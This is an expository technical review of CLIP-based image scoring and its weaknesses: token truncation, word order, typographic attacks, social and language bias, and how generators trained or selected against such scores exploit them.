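CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the text. That leaves room for roughly 50 to 60 words of ordinary English. If the software truncates a longer prompt, the words it removes have no effect on the score.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this hides a change. They were training a scorer to prefer real captions to altered copies. Some copies had a changed detail, such as "a blue fence" instead of "a red fence". Others had reordered sentences or an ending from a different caption. The captions averaged 150 words.

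Of 22,000 such pairs tested with CLIP ViT-B/32, 43% had the edit after the cut-off, so both captions got exactly the same cosine. Two prompts in a bank that differ only after the cut-off will also tie for every image.

A text encoder that accepts longer inputs would remove this problem, but the score might still not respond to the edit. In three quarters of all the pairs, the altered caption's cosine was less than 0.008 below the real one's. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.008 gives the real caption a share of only 0.69. Exact ties made up 43% of all the pairs, so more than half of the pairs that weren't tied also fell short of that gap.

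With a standard CLIP model, a researcher can put the important words first, or split a long description into short prompts and average their cosine similarities to the image. However, splitting a description into "a brown horse" and "a red fence" leaves out where the horse is.

### Asking a question instead

Lin and colleagues replaced the cosine with a question to a multimodal model. Their measure, VQAScore, is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

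VQAScore = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[text]'? Please answer yes or no." )

CLIP encodes the picture and the text separately, while a model that answers questions processes them together, so it can relate particular words to particular parts of the picture. The table shows how often each scorer got every comparison in a Winoground example right.

| Scorer | All comparisons right (%) |
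|---|---|
| People | 85.5 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0 |
| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 29.8 |
| Chance | 16.7 |
| ImageReward | 12.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.8 |
| PickScore | 6.8 |
| HPS v2 | 4.0 |

PickScore and HPS v2 did no better than CLIP, so training on people's choices between images evidently didn't make them sensitive to word order. CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained for VQAScore, uses the image encoder from a CLIP model. CLIP's image features therefore seem to contain much of the information needed to tell the pictures apart, even if the final comparison of two vectors doesn't use it.

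VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 also raised the result on counting examples from 7.8% to 54.9%, and on simpler spatial examples from 8.5% to 57.3%. On negation it scored 60% and CLIP scored zero, but there may have been as few as five examples, because every negation score that Lin and colleagues report is a multiple of 20%.

Breaking a prompt into several smaller questions worked less well. With the same CLIP-FlanT5 model, three methods that did this scored between 9.8% and 16.0% on Winoground, compared with 46.0% for the single question. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, one of these methods generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?"

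Reading descriptions more accurately also helps a scorer select images. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), people rated how well images matched their prompts, and picking the highest-scoring image from up to nine candidates improved those ratings more with VQAScore than with the other scorers. On 100 hand-picked comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, Lin and colleagues found that VQAScore predicted 84% of people's choices and CLIP 76%. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

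The method takes more compute than CLIP because a large model has to run again for each image-text pair. CLIP-FlanT5's language model alone has 11 billion parameters.

Question-based scoring has its own errors. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 7,379 questions rewritten to include a negation, and accuracy fell sharply. As models got larger, their accuracy on the negated questions first declined and then improved. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) found that no single score reliably covered every aspect of how a picture fits a complex prompt, so it combined several scores chosen for their agreement with human judgements. Lin and colleagues point out that VQAScore doesn't measure aesthetics.

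### Newer encoders and short prompts

Negation remains a problem for newer models that compare one image vector with one text vector. Alhamoud and colleagues tested SigLIP and AIMV2, a more recent image encoder, and neither beat the CLIP models on the four-way choice. Increasing the size of an OpenCLIP model from ViT-B to ViT-H didn't help. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reported in 2026 that CLIP models still returned images that did not match the negation in a search.

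The results above for word order, counting and spatial relations date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how encoders released since then perform. A researcher who plans to use complex prompts with a newer encoder can run SugarCrepe on it first. The swapped captions are the most informative part of the benchmark, because larger models improved least on swapped objects.

Most of these weaknesses hardly affect a bank of short prompts built on simple adjectives. "A beautiful photo" and "an ugly photo" fit within the 77-token limit and contain no counts, positions or negations. They also use different adjectives, so CLIP doesn't need word order to tell them apart.

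CLIP has trouble linking attributes to objects, which can affect preference scores. If it barely distinguishes "a beautiful photo of a horse" from "a photo of a beautiful horse", a dull snapshot of a beautiful horse may score well on "a beautiful photo". Putting "photo" in every prompt doesn't prevent this, because CLIP may still match "beautiful" to the horse.

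## What CLIP scores favour regardless of quality

If a dull snapshot scores well on "a beautiful photo" because it shows a beautiful horse, other dull snapshots of beautiful horses will probably score well too. This kind of error is systematic, because the same feature raises the score in one image after another. To see how it differs from random error, split the gap of image i into three parts:

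dᵢ = qᵢ + b·fᵢ + eᵢ

Here qᵢ reflects how much people like the image, eᵢ is a random error that averages zero, fᵢ is 1 if the image has some feature and 0 otherwise, and b is how much that feature adds to the score for reasons unrelated to preference.

Averaging over many images shrinks the random error but not b. Suppose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and visible lettering adds 0.01 to the gap. Two generators make equally good images, but one puts lettering in half of them and the other in a tenth. Over 400 images each, the random error in each average is about 0.0005, while the first generator's average is 0.004 higher because of the lettering. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the first generator is better, and testing more images would increase their confidence in that conclusion.

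### Words in the picture

CLIP responds to text in images, and a written word can influence its output more than the object beside it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual units inside CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*. When the researchers showed CLIP an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod", it identified an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In another example from the 2021 paper, the word "iPod" appears eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

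Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a larger scale in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, then made a second version of each with the note blanked out and a third with the word added digitally. They compared each image with two labels, the object's name and the word on the note, and took the closer one as the model's answer. The table shows how often the answer was the object's name.

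| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's private set | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private set | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Across 99 models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital words by 36. Accuracy fell further when the notes were larger, and larger models were not noticeably more resistant. The ResNet-50, the type of encoder that CLIP-IQA uses, matched the image to the handwritten word rather than the object 63% of the time.

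### Captions that repeat the picture's text

CLIP probably learned to read because web captions often repeat the words in a picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that 54.6% of nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images contained text, and that in 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words. Contrastive training rewards reading because a model can match a book cover to a caption that contains its title by reading alone.

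To find out how much these words contribute to CLIP's scores, the researchers erased them and filled in the background. As a control, they also erased random areas of similar shape, because any erasure removes some of the picture. The table gives the average cosine similarity between image and caption for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Image | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text | 0.336 |
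| With text, after erasing random areas | 0.326 |
| With text, after erasing the text | 0.297 |

Erasing the text in the images lowered the cosine by 0.029 more than erasing random areas did. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.029 multiplies a prompt's odds by about 18. The 0.029 figure may be too high for images in general, because LAION includes only image-caption pairs with a cosine of at least 0.28, and some may have qualified only because of the text in the image.

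The same study also tested images that showed only a word on a plain background. Their average cosine with the word was 0.317 for OpenAI's model, almost as high as the cosine between a text-free photograph and its caption. For the OpenCLIP model it was 0.368, which the researchers take as a sign that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text. On SCAM, however, OpenAI's models lost the most accuracy, which suggests the opposite. SCAM is the better evidence because it compares two cosines from the same model, while cosines from different checkpoints have different baselines.

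Text inside an image can also change which generator appears to be best. *TikZero* (2025) studied systems that draw figures from captions, replacing every visible letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and recalculating CLIPScore. The human-made figures kept only 50.8% of their original score, and GPT-4o's kept 41.9%. One system had outscored the paper's own basic models, but that lead disappeared with the letters changed, so the lead had come mainly from copying the caption's words into the figure.

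### What lettering does to a bank

An image that contains the word "beautiful" may gain on the prompt "a beautiful photo", whatever the rest of it looks like. In this invented example, the same beach photograph has different lettering in each row:

| Lettering | Cosine with "a beautiful photo" | Cosine with "an ugly photo" | Bank score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.73 |
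| "Beautiful" on a sign | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.92 |
| "Ugly" on a sign | 0.245 | 0.250 | 0.38 |
| "Photo" in a watermark | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.73 |

A watermark containing the word "photo" has no effect on the score because both prompts contain that word. "Beautiful" appears in only one prompt, so most of its effect remains. Greeting cards, travel posters and magazine covers with "beautiful" printed on them could therefore score higher, and a generator trained on the score could learn to write the word in its images.

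SCAM compared written words with the names of objects, so its results don't show the size of the effect for words about quality. A researcher can measure that effect for a particular bank by writing "beautiful" on copies of a few hundred images and averaging the change in the gap. Writing an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" on other copies would separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of covering part of the picture.

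### Repairs for text in images

Early fixes for CLIP's sensitivity to misleading text in images required some training. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists three. One learns a transformation of CLIP's output. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on images with misleading text and blends the new weights with the old ones. Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a learned token to the prompt before each class name.

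Newer methods change only the parts of the image encoder that respond to text. A Vision Transformer summarises a picture using attention heads, each of which collects information from selected patches. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each head's attention falls on patches containing text. They switched off the most text-focused heads one at a time, keeping only changes that improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. This affected at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Some of these heads also matter for ordinary pictures. The most text-focused head in ViT-B responded to watermarks and copyright tags in standard test photographs.

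Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find the text-focused heads by sampling random directions in each head's output and measuring how strongly the response along each direction comes from patches with text, rather than by testing the heads one by one. They then stop the text-focused heads from passing on information from the patches. The search takes 1,280 images and less than a minute on one graphics card. The table shows results for five LAION-2B models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words.

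| Model | Correct object, before → after | Written word chosen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% → 68.7% | 30.8% → 12.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% → 68.9% | 39.0% → 21.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% → 76.2% | 42.0% → 14.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% → 68.8% | 45.8% → 23.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% → 75.7% | 32.5% → 15.3% |

The average accuracy after this repair was 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for Dyslexify with the same amount of data and 63.6% for Defense-Prefix. On ordinary photographs, the three methods scored 81.0%, 81.3% and 81.4%. The loss of general accuracy is therefore small, but the written word still determined the prediction in 13% to 23% of cases.

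A repaired model is also worse at tasks that require reading. If a user asks for a shop sign with the word "Open", the scorer should be able to check the word. A researcher could use the original model to score how well an image fits the request and a repaired one to score it against the bank of quality prompts. Both newer repairs were designed for Vision Transformers, so a bank that uses a ResNet-50 needs another method. The simplest is to erase any detected text, score the images again and inspect those whose scores change a lot.

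*Parrot Captions* removed every LAION-2B image with detected text, kept 107 million of the best remaining pairs and trained CLIP on them from scratch. The average cosine between a single word and an image of that word written out fell to 0.163, but ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 66.6% for the OpenCLIP model trained on all of LAION-2B. Much of that loss probably comes from using about a twentieth of the data. In smaller tests with 12 million pairs each, a ResNet-50 reached 40.9% when trained on images without text and only 36.0% when trained on a random sample.

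### Associations between people and words

CLIP also learned from web pages to associate certain words with certain groups of people. OpenAI found an immigration unit that responds to Latin America and a Middle East unit associated with terrorism.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2023 study of such associations by Mandal and colleagues. They collected 1,260 images by searching Google for "man" and "woman" in the languages of nine world regions, then used CLIP to label the images from a list of occupations and a list of personality adjectives. They measured how strongly the chosen labels were linked to male or female terms, and found that CLIP associated "knowledgeable" with men and "feminine" with women.

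*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites similar findings about occupations and race. In one study, CLIP labelled men "executive" or "doctor" more often than women, and it misclassified Black people as non-human more often than people of other racial groups. In another, its embeddings of white people were more strongly associated with being American.

Words such as "attractive" and "professional" can bring these associations into a preference score. Suppose people write "a professional photo" twice as often beside pictures of men as beside otherwise similar pictures of women, and "an amateur photo" equally often beside both. A perfectly trained CLIP model at its learned temperature would then give the men's pictures a gap that is larger by

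τ log 2 ≈ 0.007 at τ = 0.01

If a picture of a woman scores 0.50, the matching picture of a man scores 0.67. Better training would not remove this difference, because a model that fit the captions perfectly would reproduce it.

"Professional" is also ambiguous. It can describe the photographer's skill or the person in the picture, so a prompt meant to describe the photograph may favour people in suits. "Attractive" has the same problem, and a portrait's high score may reflect the face rather than the photograph.

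### Whose images a CLIP filter discards

DataComp used OpenAI's CLIP to select data from CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, for training other models. Hong and colleagues repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs, keeping the 30% whose image and text had the highest cosine similarity. They then compared how often pairs about different groups passed the filter.

Texts that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter less often than texts that mentioned other identities. The researchers also ran face-analysis software on a random sample of 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 with exactly one detected face. Images labelled male passed about 3.8 percentage points more often than those labelled female. Male images outnumbered female images by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Images of girls and young women passed more often than those of males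 of the same age, but the pattern reversed above the age of 20.

A second method, which grouped faces by how CLIP represents them, gave similar results for gender, with 28% of male and 25% of female images passing. For race, images grouped as Asian passed least often, followed by White, Latino and Black. Among images grouped as Black, 35% of men's and 29% of women's passed. These results would be hard to guess from knowing which groups CLIP generally favours, so a researcher needs to test each bank directly.

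English texts passed 48% of the time, and the next highest rates were mostly for Western European languages. Websites with Western country domains also tended to pass more often than others. Some of these regional differences remained among English texts alone, although they were smaller.

The audit doesn't show that belonging to a group caused an image to fail. The software can mislabel people, and some groups' images may come from websites with less accurate descriptions, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A low pass rate also means that many of a group's images matched their own captions poorly, not that CLIP placed them closer to "an ugly photo".

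But the filter affects what later models learn. An OpenCLIP model trained on DataComp-1B gets fewer examples from the groups and regions that the filter discards, so what it associates with "a beautiful photo" depends more on the others. Images from stock photo sites passed the filter more often than those from any other category of website, so the model also gets more of them, which may shape what it associates with "professional". Filtering can also pass on CLIP's tendency to be misled by written words. In SCAM, a ViT-B/16 trained on unfiltered CommonPool data identified 88.7% of the objects beside handwritten words, while one trained on a portion selected by OpenAI's CLIP identified 71.2%.

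### Prompts in German and English

The language of a prompt can change the score even when the image stays the same. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, generated portraits for 151 occupations with five image generators, using German and English versions of prompts such as "A photo of the face of an accountant." They measured the cosine similarity between images and prompts with CLIP ViT-L/14.

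CLIP gave German prompts much lower similarity scores with their images than it gave English prompts. CLIP itself contributes to this gap, because it scored the images made from German prompts as closer to the English translation than to the original German text. Scores with the English translation were especially high for DALL·E 3, which rewrites German prompts in English before generating an image. The generators may also have followed German prompts less accurately.

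If a scorer compares images with users' own prompts, German speakers may therefore get lower scores for equally good images. A bank with all its prompts in German avoids part of this problem, because a drop that affects both prompts equally cancels. The gap between the two cosines may still be less informative, since CLIP learned mostly from English captions. Mixing languages within a bank is riskier. If German wording lowers a cosine by 0.02, pairing "ein schönes Foto" with "an ugly photo" lowers every image's gap by 0.02. At τ = 0.01, that reduces a score of 0.73 to 0.27.

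Translation can also add information about gender. "Accountant" can refer to anyone, but the German "Buchhalter" is grammatically masculine, and a woman would usually be called a "Buchhalterin". A prompt bank about occupations may therefore favour different pictures after translation, even if every word is translated correctly.

### What an antonym pair cancels

An antonym pair ranks images by v·(c₁ − c₂). If a feature moves the image embedding v by u without changing its length much, the gap changes by u·(c₁ − c₂), which is zero only when the feature changes both cosines equally. The invented table below shows that case and three others for "a professional photo" and "an amateur photo":

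| Feature | Change in wanted cosine | Change in unwanted cosine | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Photo" in a watermark | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0 |
| Business suit | +0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Home kitchen | 0 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| Office | +0.010 | −0.010 | +0.020 |

The last row shows that a prompt pair can make a bias worse. If web captions often describe offices as "professional" and rarely as "amateur", subtracting one cosine from the other adds the two effects. Replacing the unwanted prompt with a neutral one, such as "a photo", would halve this bias but would also remove any useful information in "amateur".

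Measuring a social bias requires pictures that differ in little except the people they show, such as those in the Chicago Face Database. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the database's 597 photographs as standardised, with each face filling the same part of the frame against a white background. The people in them identified their own race and gender. If a prompt bank for photographic quality consistently gives one group higher scores on these pictures, differences in composition are unlikely to explain it.

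Generated faces allow larger tests. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) uses 13,200 faces made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 200 for each combination of trait, race and gender. But the generator has its own associations. If it lights "attractive" faces more carefully, a difference in CLIP score may come from the lighting rather than the face.

### Reducing social bias and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the prompts. "A sharp, well-lit photo" is less likely to make the CLIP score depend on the person pictured than "an attractive photo" or "a professional photo" is. The resulting score is narrower, because people also care about expression, mood and subject, which these words leave out.

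A researcher can also subtract each group's average gap before comparing images. This makes the group averages equal, but it requires a group label for every image, and software can assign the wrong one. The correction also hides real differences in quality that the researcher should report. If a generator draws one group's faces badly, the correction raises those images to the same average as the others.

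Another approach removes a direction from the score, much as the learned transformation does for written words. Let w = c₁ − c₂, and let u be a vector of length one that separates, for example, pictures of men from pictures of women. The corrected direction is

w′ = w − (w·u)u

The score v·w′ no longer changes when an image moves along u. Scoring new images requires no group labels, but the result depends on how well u captures the difference. If the pictures used to find u show men outdoors and women indoors, the correction also removes information about lighting and background. The researcher therefore has to check the corrected score against people's choices.

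Removing one direction also leaves other associations in place, so a correction for gender may do nothing about age or nationality. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in nine categories of possible bias, including occupation, criminal justice and appearance. Each new checkpoint or prompt needs its own test.

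## What happens when images are optimised for the score

A bias of 0.01 in the gap between two prompts may do little harm when a researcher scores finished photographs. It matters more when images are optimised for the score, because exploiting the bias may be the easiest way to raise the score. A bank score can then stand in for preference only if it still ranks the optimised images in order of preference.

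There is a general reason to doubt that it will. Researchers check a scorer on a particular range of images, and within that range high scores tend to go with good images. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain, strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. Features that merely accompanied quality can then dominate the score, and high-contrast image artifacts are one of their examples. How far the images move depends on the method:

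| Method | What changes | What limits the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n images | Which image the researcher keeps | No kind of image becomes more than n times as common |
| Optimising the starting noise | The random noise behind one image | The unchanged generator must still produce the image |
| Following the score's gradient | The generator's weights, or the pixels | Nothing, unless the researcher adds a limit |
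| Reinforcement learning | The generator's weights, over many rounds | The generator must produce an image before training can reward it |

### Picking the best of n images

Suppose a researcher generates n images from one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between the score and how much people like an image. If both follow a bell curve, the winner should be better liked than the average image by

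expected gain = r · mₙ standard deviations

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. The gain keeps rising with n, but slowly. The calculation assumes that the score is equally reliable for rare images, which is where it is most likely to fail. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that puts it at the top of the ranking, such as the word "beautiful" written across it. The table shows both effects for r = 0.6, roughly CLIP-IQA's correlation with human ratings on photographs.

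| Images generated | mₙ | Expected gain without the flaw | Chance that a flawed image wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | over 99.9% |

Going from 100 images to 10,000 adds only 0.8 standard deviations to the expected gain, but makes it almost certain that the highest-scoring image is flawed. With eight images, the flaw has little effect.

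*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* gives a general form of this limit. Choosing one of K images multiplies the probability of any particular image by less than K, so a small K keeps the results close to the generator's usual output. The benefit can also be small. Kirstain and colleagues had CLIP choose from 100 images. In an indirect comparison, its choices did no better with human judges than single random images generated from the user's plain prompt.

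### Optimising the starting noise

Given the same prompt and the same starting noise, many generators can produce the same picture again. A researcher can leave the generator unchanged and adjust the noise z to raise the score r of the resulting image:

new z = z + α · (gradient of r with respect to z)

Here α is the step size. This is a directed search, so it can find images that random sampling would almost never produce. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that this also lets it exploit a scorer's mistakes more easily than picking the best of n images does.

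They show this with an earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, DNO produced almost completely black images that left out the white cat in the prompt.

The aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input, so its score does not penalise the missing fly. A fixed prompt bank of "a beautiful photo" and "an ugly photo" has the same problem, because neither prompt mentions the fly.

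DNO already included a limit on how far the noise could move. Zhai and colleagues prove that this isn't enough, because two nearly identical noises can lead to very different pictures. Their method, MIRA, adds a penalty on the change in the images themselves:

loss = −r + β · KL(images from the new noise ‖ images from the original noise)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the divergence exactly would take too much computation here, so MIRA approximates it using the generator's denoising steps. In a human study, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, although MIRA's average reward was lower. Each image took 50 rounds of adjustment with 100 denoising steps each, as many steps as generating 50 ordinary images, not counting the gradient calculations.

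### Following the gradient of the score

Noise optimisation can only find images that the generator can make, but changing the pixels directly removes that limit. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels contains 150,528 numbers. Small changes to many of these numbers can each move the score slightly in the same direction, adding up to a large change in the score even though the picture looks the same to a person. Images altered in this way are called adversarial.

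A calculation shows how much room a prompt bank leaves for this. A two-prompt bank ranks images by v·(c₁ − c₂), and since v has length one, the largest possible gap is the length of c₁ − c₂. If the two prompts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, that length is

√(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45

Ordinary images might have gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, so the highest possible gap is at least about 15 times as large. An embedding that reached it would have a cosine of 0.22 with "a beautiful photo" and −0.22 with "an ugly photo". The first value is typical, but cosines between real images and captions are almost never negative, so the image would get its near-perfect score by being less like "an ugly photo" than any ordinary picture is. Perhaps no picture has exactly this embedding, but optimisation pushes towards it, and no one has checked the score against human judgements in that region.

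An image can also be a hub that lies close to many texts, which raises its plain CLIPScore. Using an antonym pair mostly cancels this effect, but an optimiser can still move the image's embedding along c₁ − c₂.

The gradient can also change the generator's weights, which affects every image it makes afterwards. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a generator for plain CLIP similarity to the user's prompt and tracked three other scorers. ICT measures fit to the prompt, while HPS and HP are trained to predict human preference. The table gives the percentage change in each score from the original generator, with the starting value in brackets.

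| Training step | CLIP (0.29) | HPS (0.26) | HP (0.78) | ICT (0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | +3.40 | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| 300 | +6.56 | −2.58 | −1.00 | +4.45 |
| 400 | +7.27 | −2.78 | −4.38 | +6.16 |

Over the first 200 steps, CLIP's score rose with almost no loss on the preference scorers. Over the last 100, CLIP's score gained only 0.7 percentage points while HP lost another 3.4. The relation between CLIP's score and predicted preference therefore went from roughly neutral to negative during training. One possible reason is that CLIP tends to give lower scores to images with details the prompt doesn't mention, so a generator can raise its score by leaving them out.

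CLIP's score rose by a total of only about 0.021 in cosine similarity. Liang and colleagues' reinforcement learning run raised it by 0.118, more than five times as much. The table's evidence about people is indirect, because HPS and HP are also models and no one judged these images.

### Training the generator by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only the scorer's ratings of finished images, not its gradient. Following the gradient gives more direct access to the scorer's weaknesses, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily more prone to exploiting them. But training can continue for thousands of steps, and the changes build up in the generator.

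Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards. These included HPS v2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a multimodal model tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt. The researchers also tried HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together.

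Each reward mainly improved the scores most closely related to it. Training on HPS v2 raised HPS v2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were in the right places. Training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. Images from the HPS v2 run became brightly coloured and oversaturated before the run collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle.

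All the rewards also allowed structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. The table shows how often several scorers rated the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Built on | Ties | Accuracy |
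|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP's image embedding | 0 | 0.42 |
| HPS v2 | CLIP, tuned on human choices | 0 | 0.53 |
| ORM | A multimodal model | 149 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | An object detector | 143 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, tuned on human choices | 7 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | A multimodal model asked about artifacts | 2 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 0.035. HPS v2 is therefore no better than chance on this test, and the aesthetic predictor is probably worse than chance. In one example, HPS v2 scored a clean picture of a bird above a pair of scissors at 0.280 and a flawed one at 0.299. Training a generator on that reward would push it towards the flawed version.

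Hong and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, gave the best result. Its reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. Some of ArtifactReward's lead may come from being tuned for this kind of fault.

Optimisation didn't always make the images worse overall. The next table gives WISE scores for a smaller and a larger version of Janus-Pro. WISE is a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the images, and its overall score also includes aesthetics and consistency with the prompt.

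| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS v2 | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPS v2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |

Optimising for HPS v2 improved the small model and harmed the large one. A weak generator has obvious faults that a rough scorer can help remove. A stronger generator has fewer of these, so more of any further rise in the score may come from the scorer's mistakes. A reward that worked on an older generator may therefore fail on a newer one.

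### A score corrected for reward hacking

If a reward can rise while the images get worse, researchers need another way to measure progress. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and a reward for writing requested words correctly. A text-recognition program scored each image from 0 to 1. It was less reliable on slanted lettering, and gave only 0.50 to one image whose words were correct. Training with Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement learning method, raised the reward by making the lettering large and straight until it crowded out the rest of the picture.

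Their corrected score combines the reward r with ratings from UnifiedReward, a multimodal scorer that grades fit to the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. With û as the average of the three ratings:

corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

They also asked 21 people to choose the best of four images, one from each model, for 20 prompts. GDRO is their own training method.

| Model | Text score | Corrected score | Votes for best overall quality | GPU hours |
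|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 0.449 | 33.1% | – |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 0.548 | 17.9% | 60 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 0.481 | 8.1% | 149 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 33.8% | 30 |

Between steps 160 and 400, Flow-GRPO's text score, which served as its reward, rose from 0.871 to 0.954, but its share of the votes for image quality fell by more than half. People saw little difference in the accuracy of the words, and 83% of their votes on that question were for a tie among the trained models.

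The corrected score ranks the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints in the same order as the human votes only because the formula subtracts 3 from û. Without the subtraction, multiplying r by û gives 2.96 at step 160 and 3.14 at step 400, so the more heavily hacked model would score higher. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because û mostly fell between 3 and 4. For a second task, which tested object counts, colours and positions, they left out the rating for fit to the prompt because it rose with the hacking. A corrected score is useful for seeing when training goes wrong, but its constants need checking against human votes.

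### Retraining on the selected images

Selection can also build up over several generations of models. Someone generates images, keeps the ones that score highest, trains a new generator on them and repeats the process. This already happens informally, since users of image generators often choose one of four results and public datasets such as JourneyDB collect the chosen images.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models* describes what happens when each choice is made from a large pool and the new generator learns the selected images perfectly. If p₀(x) is the original probability of image x and r(x) its reward, then after t rounds

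pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp( t · r(x) )

Small differences in score compound over successive rounds. If two images have bank scores of 0.9 and 0.8, each round multiplies the probability of the first relative to the second by 1.1. After 25 rounds the factor is 12, and for a difference of 0.5 it is about 270,000. If no real images are added, the generator eventually produces only images with the highest reward. Adding real images in every round keeps the generator within a bounded distance of them while still raising the average reward.

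Falahati and colleagues tested whether using several rewards could prevent this collapse without real images. They used a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of 25 rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, and a reward model selected 2,500 of them for retraining. The rewards were PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. When they used more than one reward, they drew one at random for each selection.

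They measured the result with FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better.

| Rewards used for selection | FID |
|---|---|
| One | about 60–72 |
| Two | about 52–58 |
| Three | about 44 |

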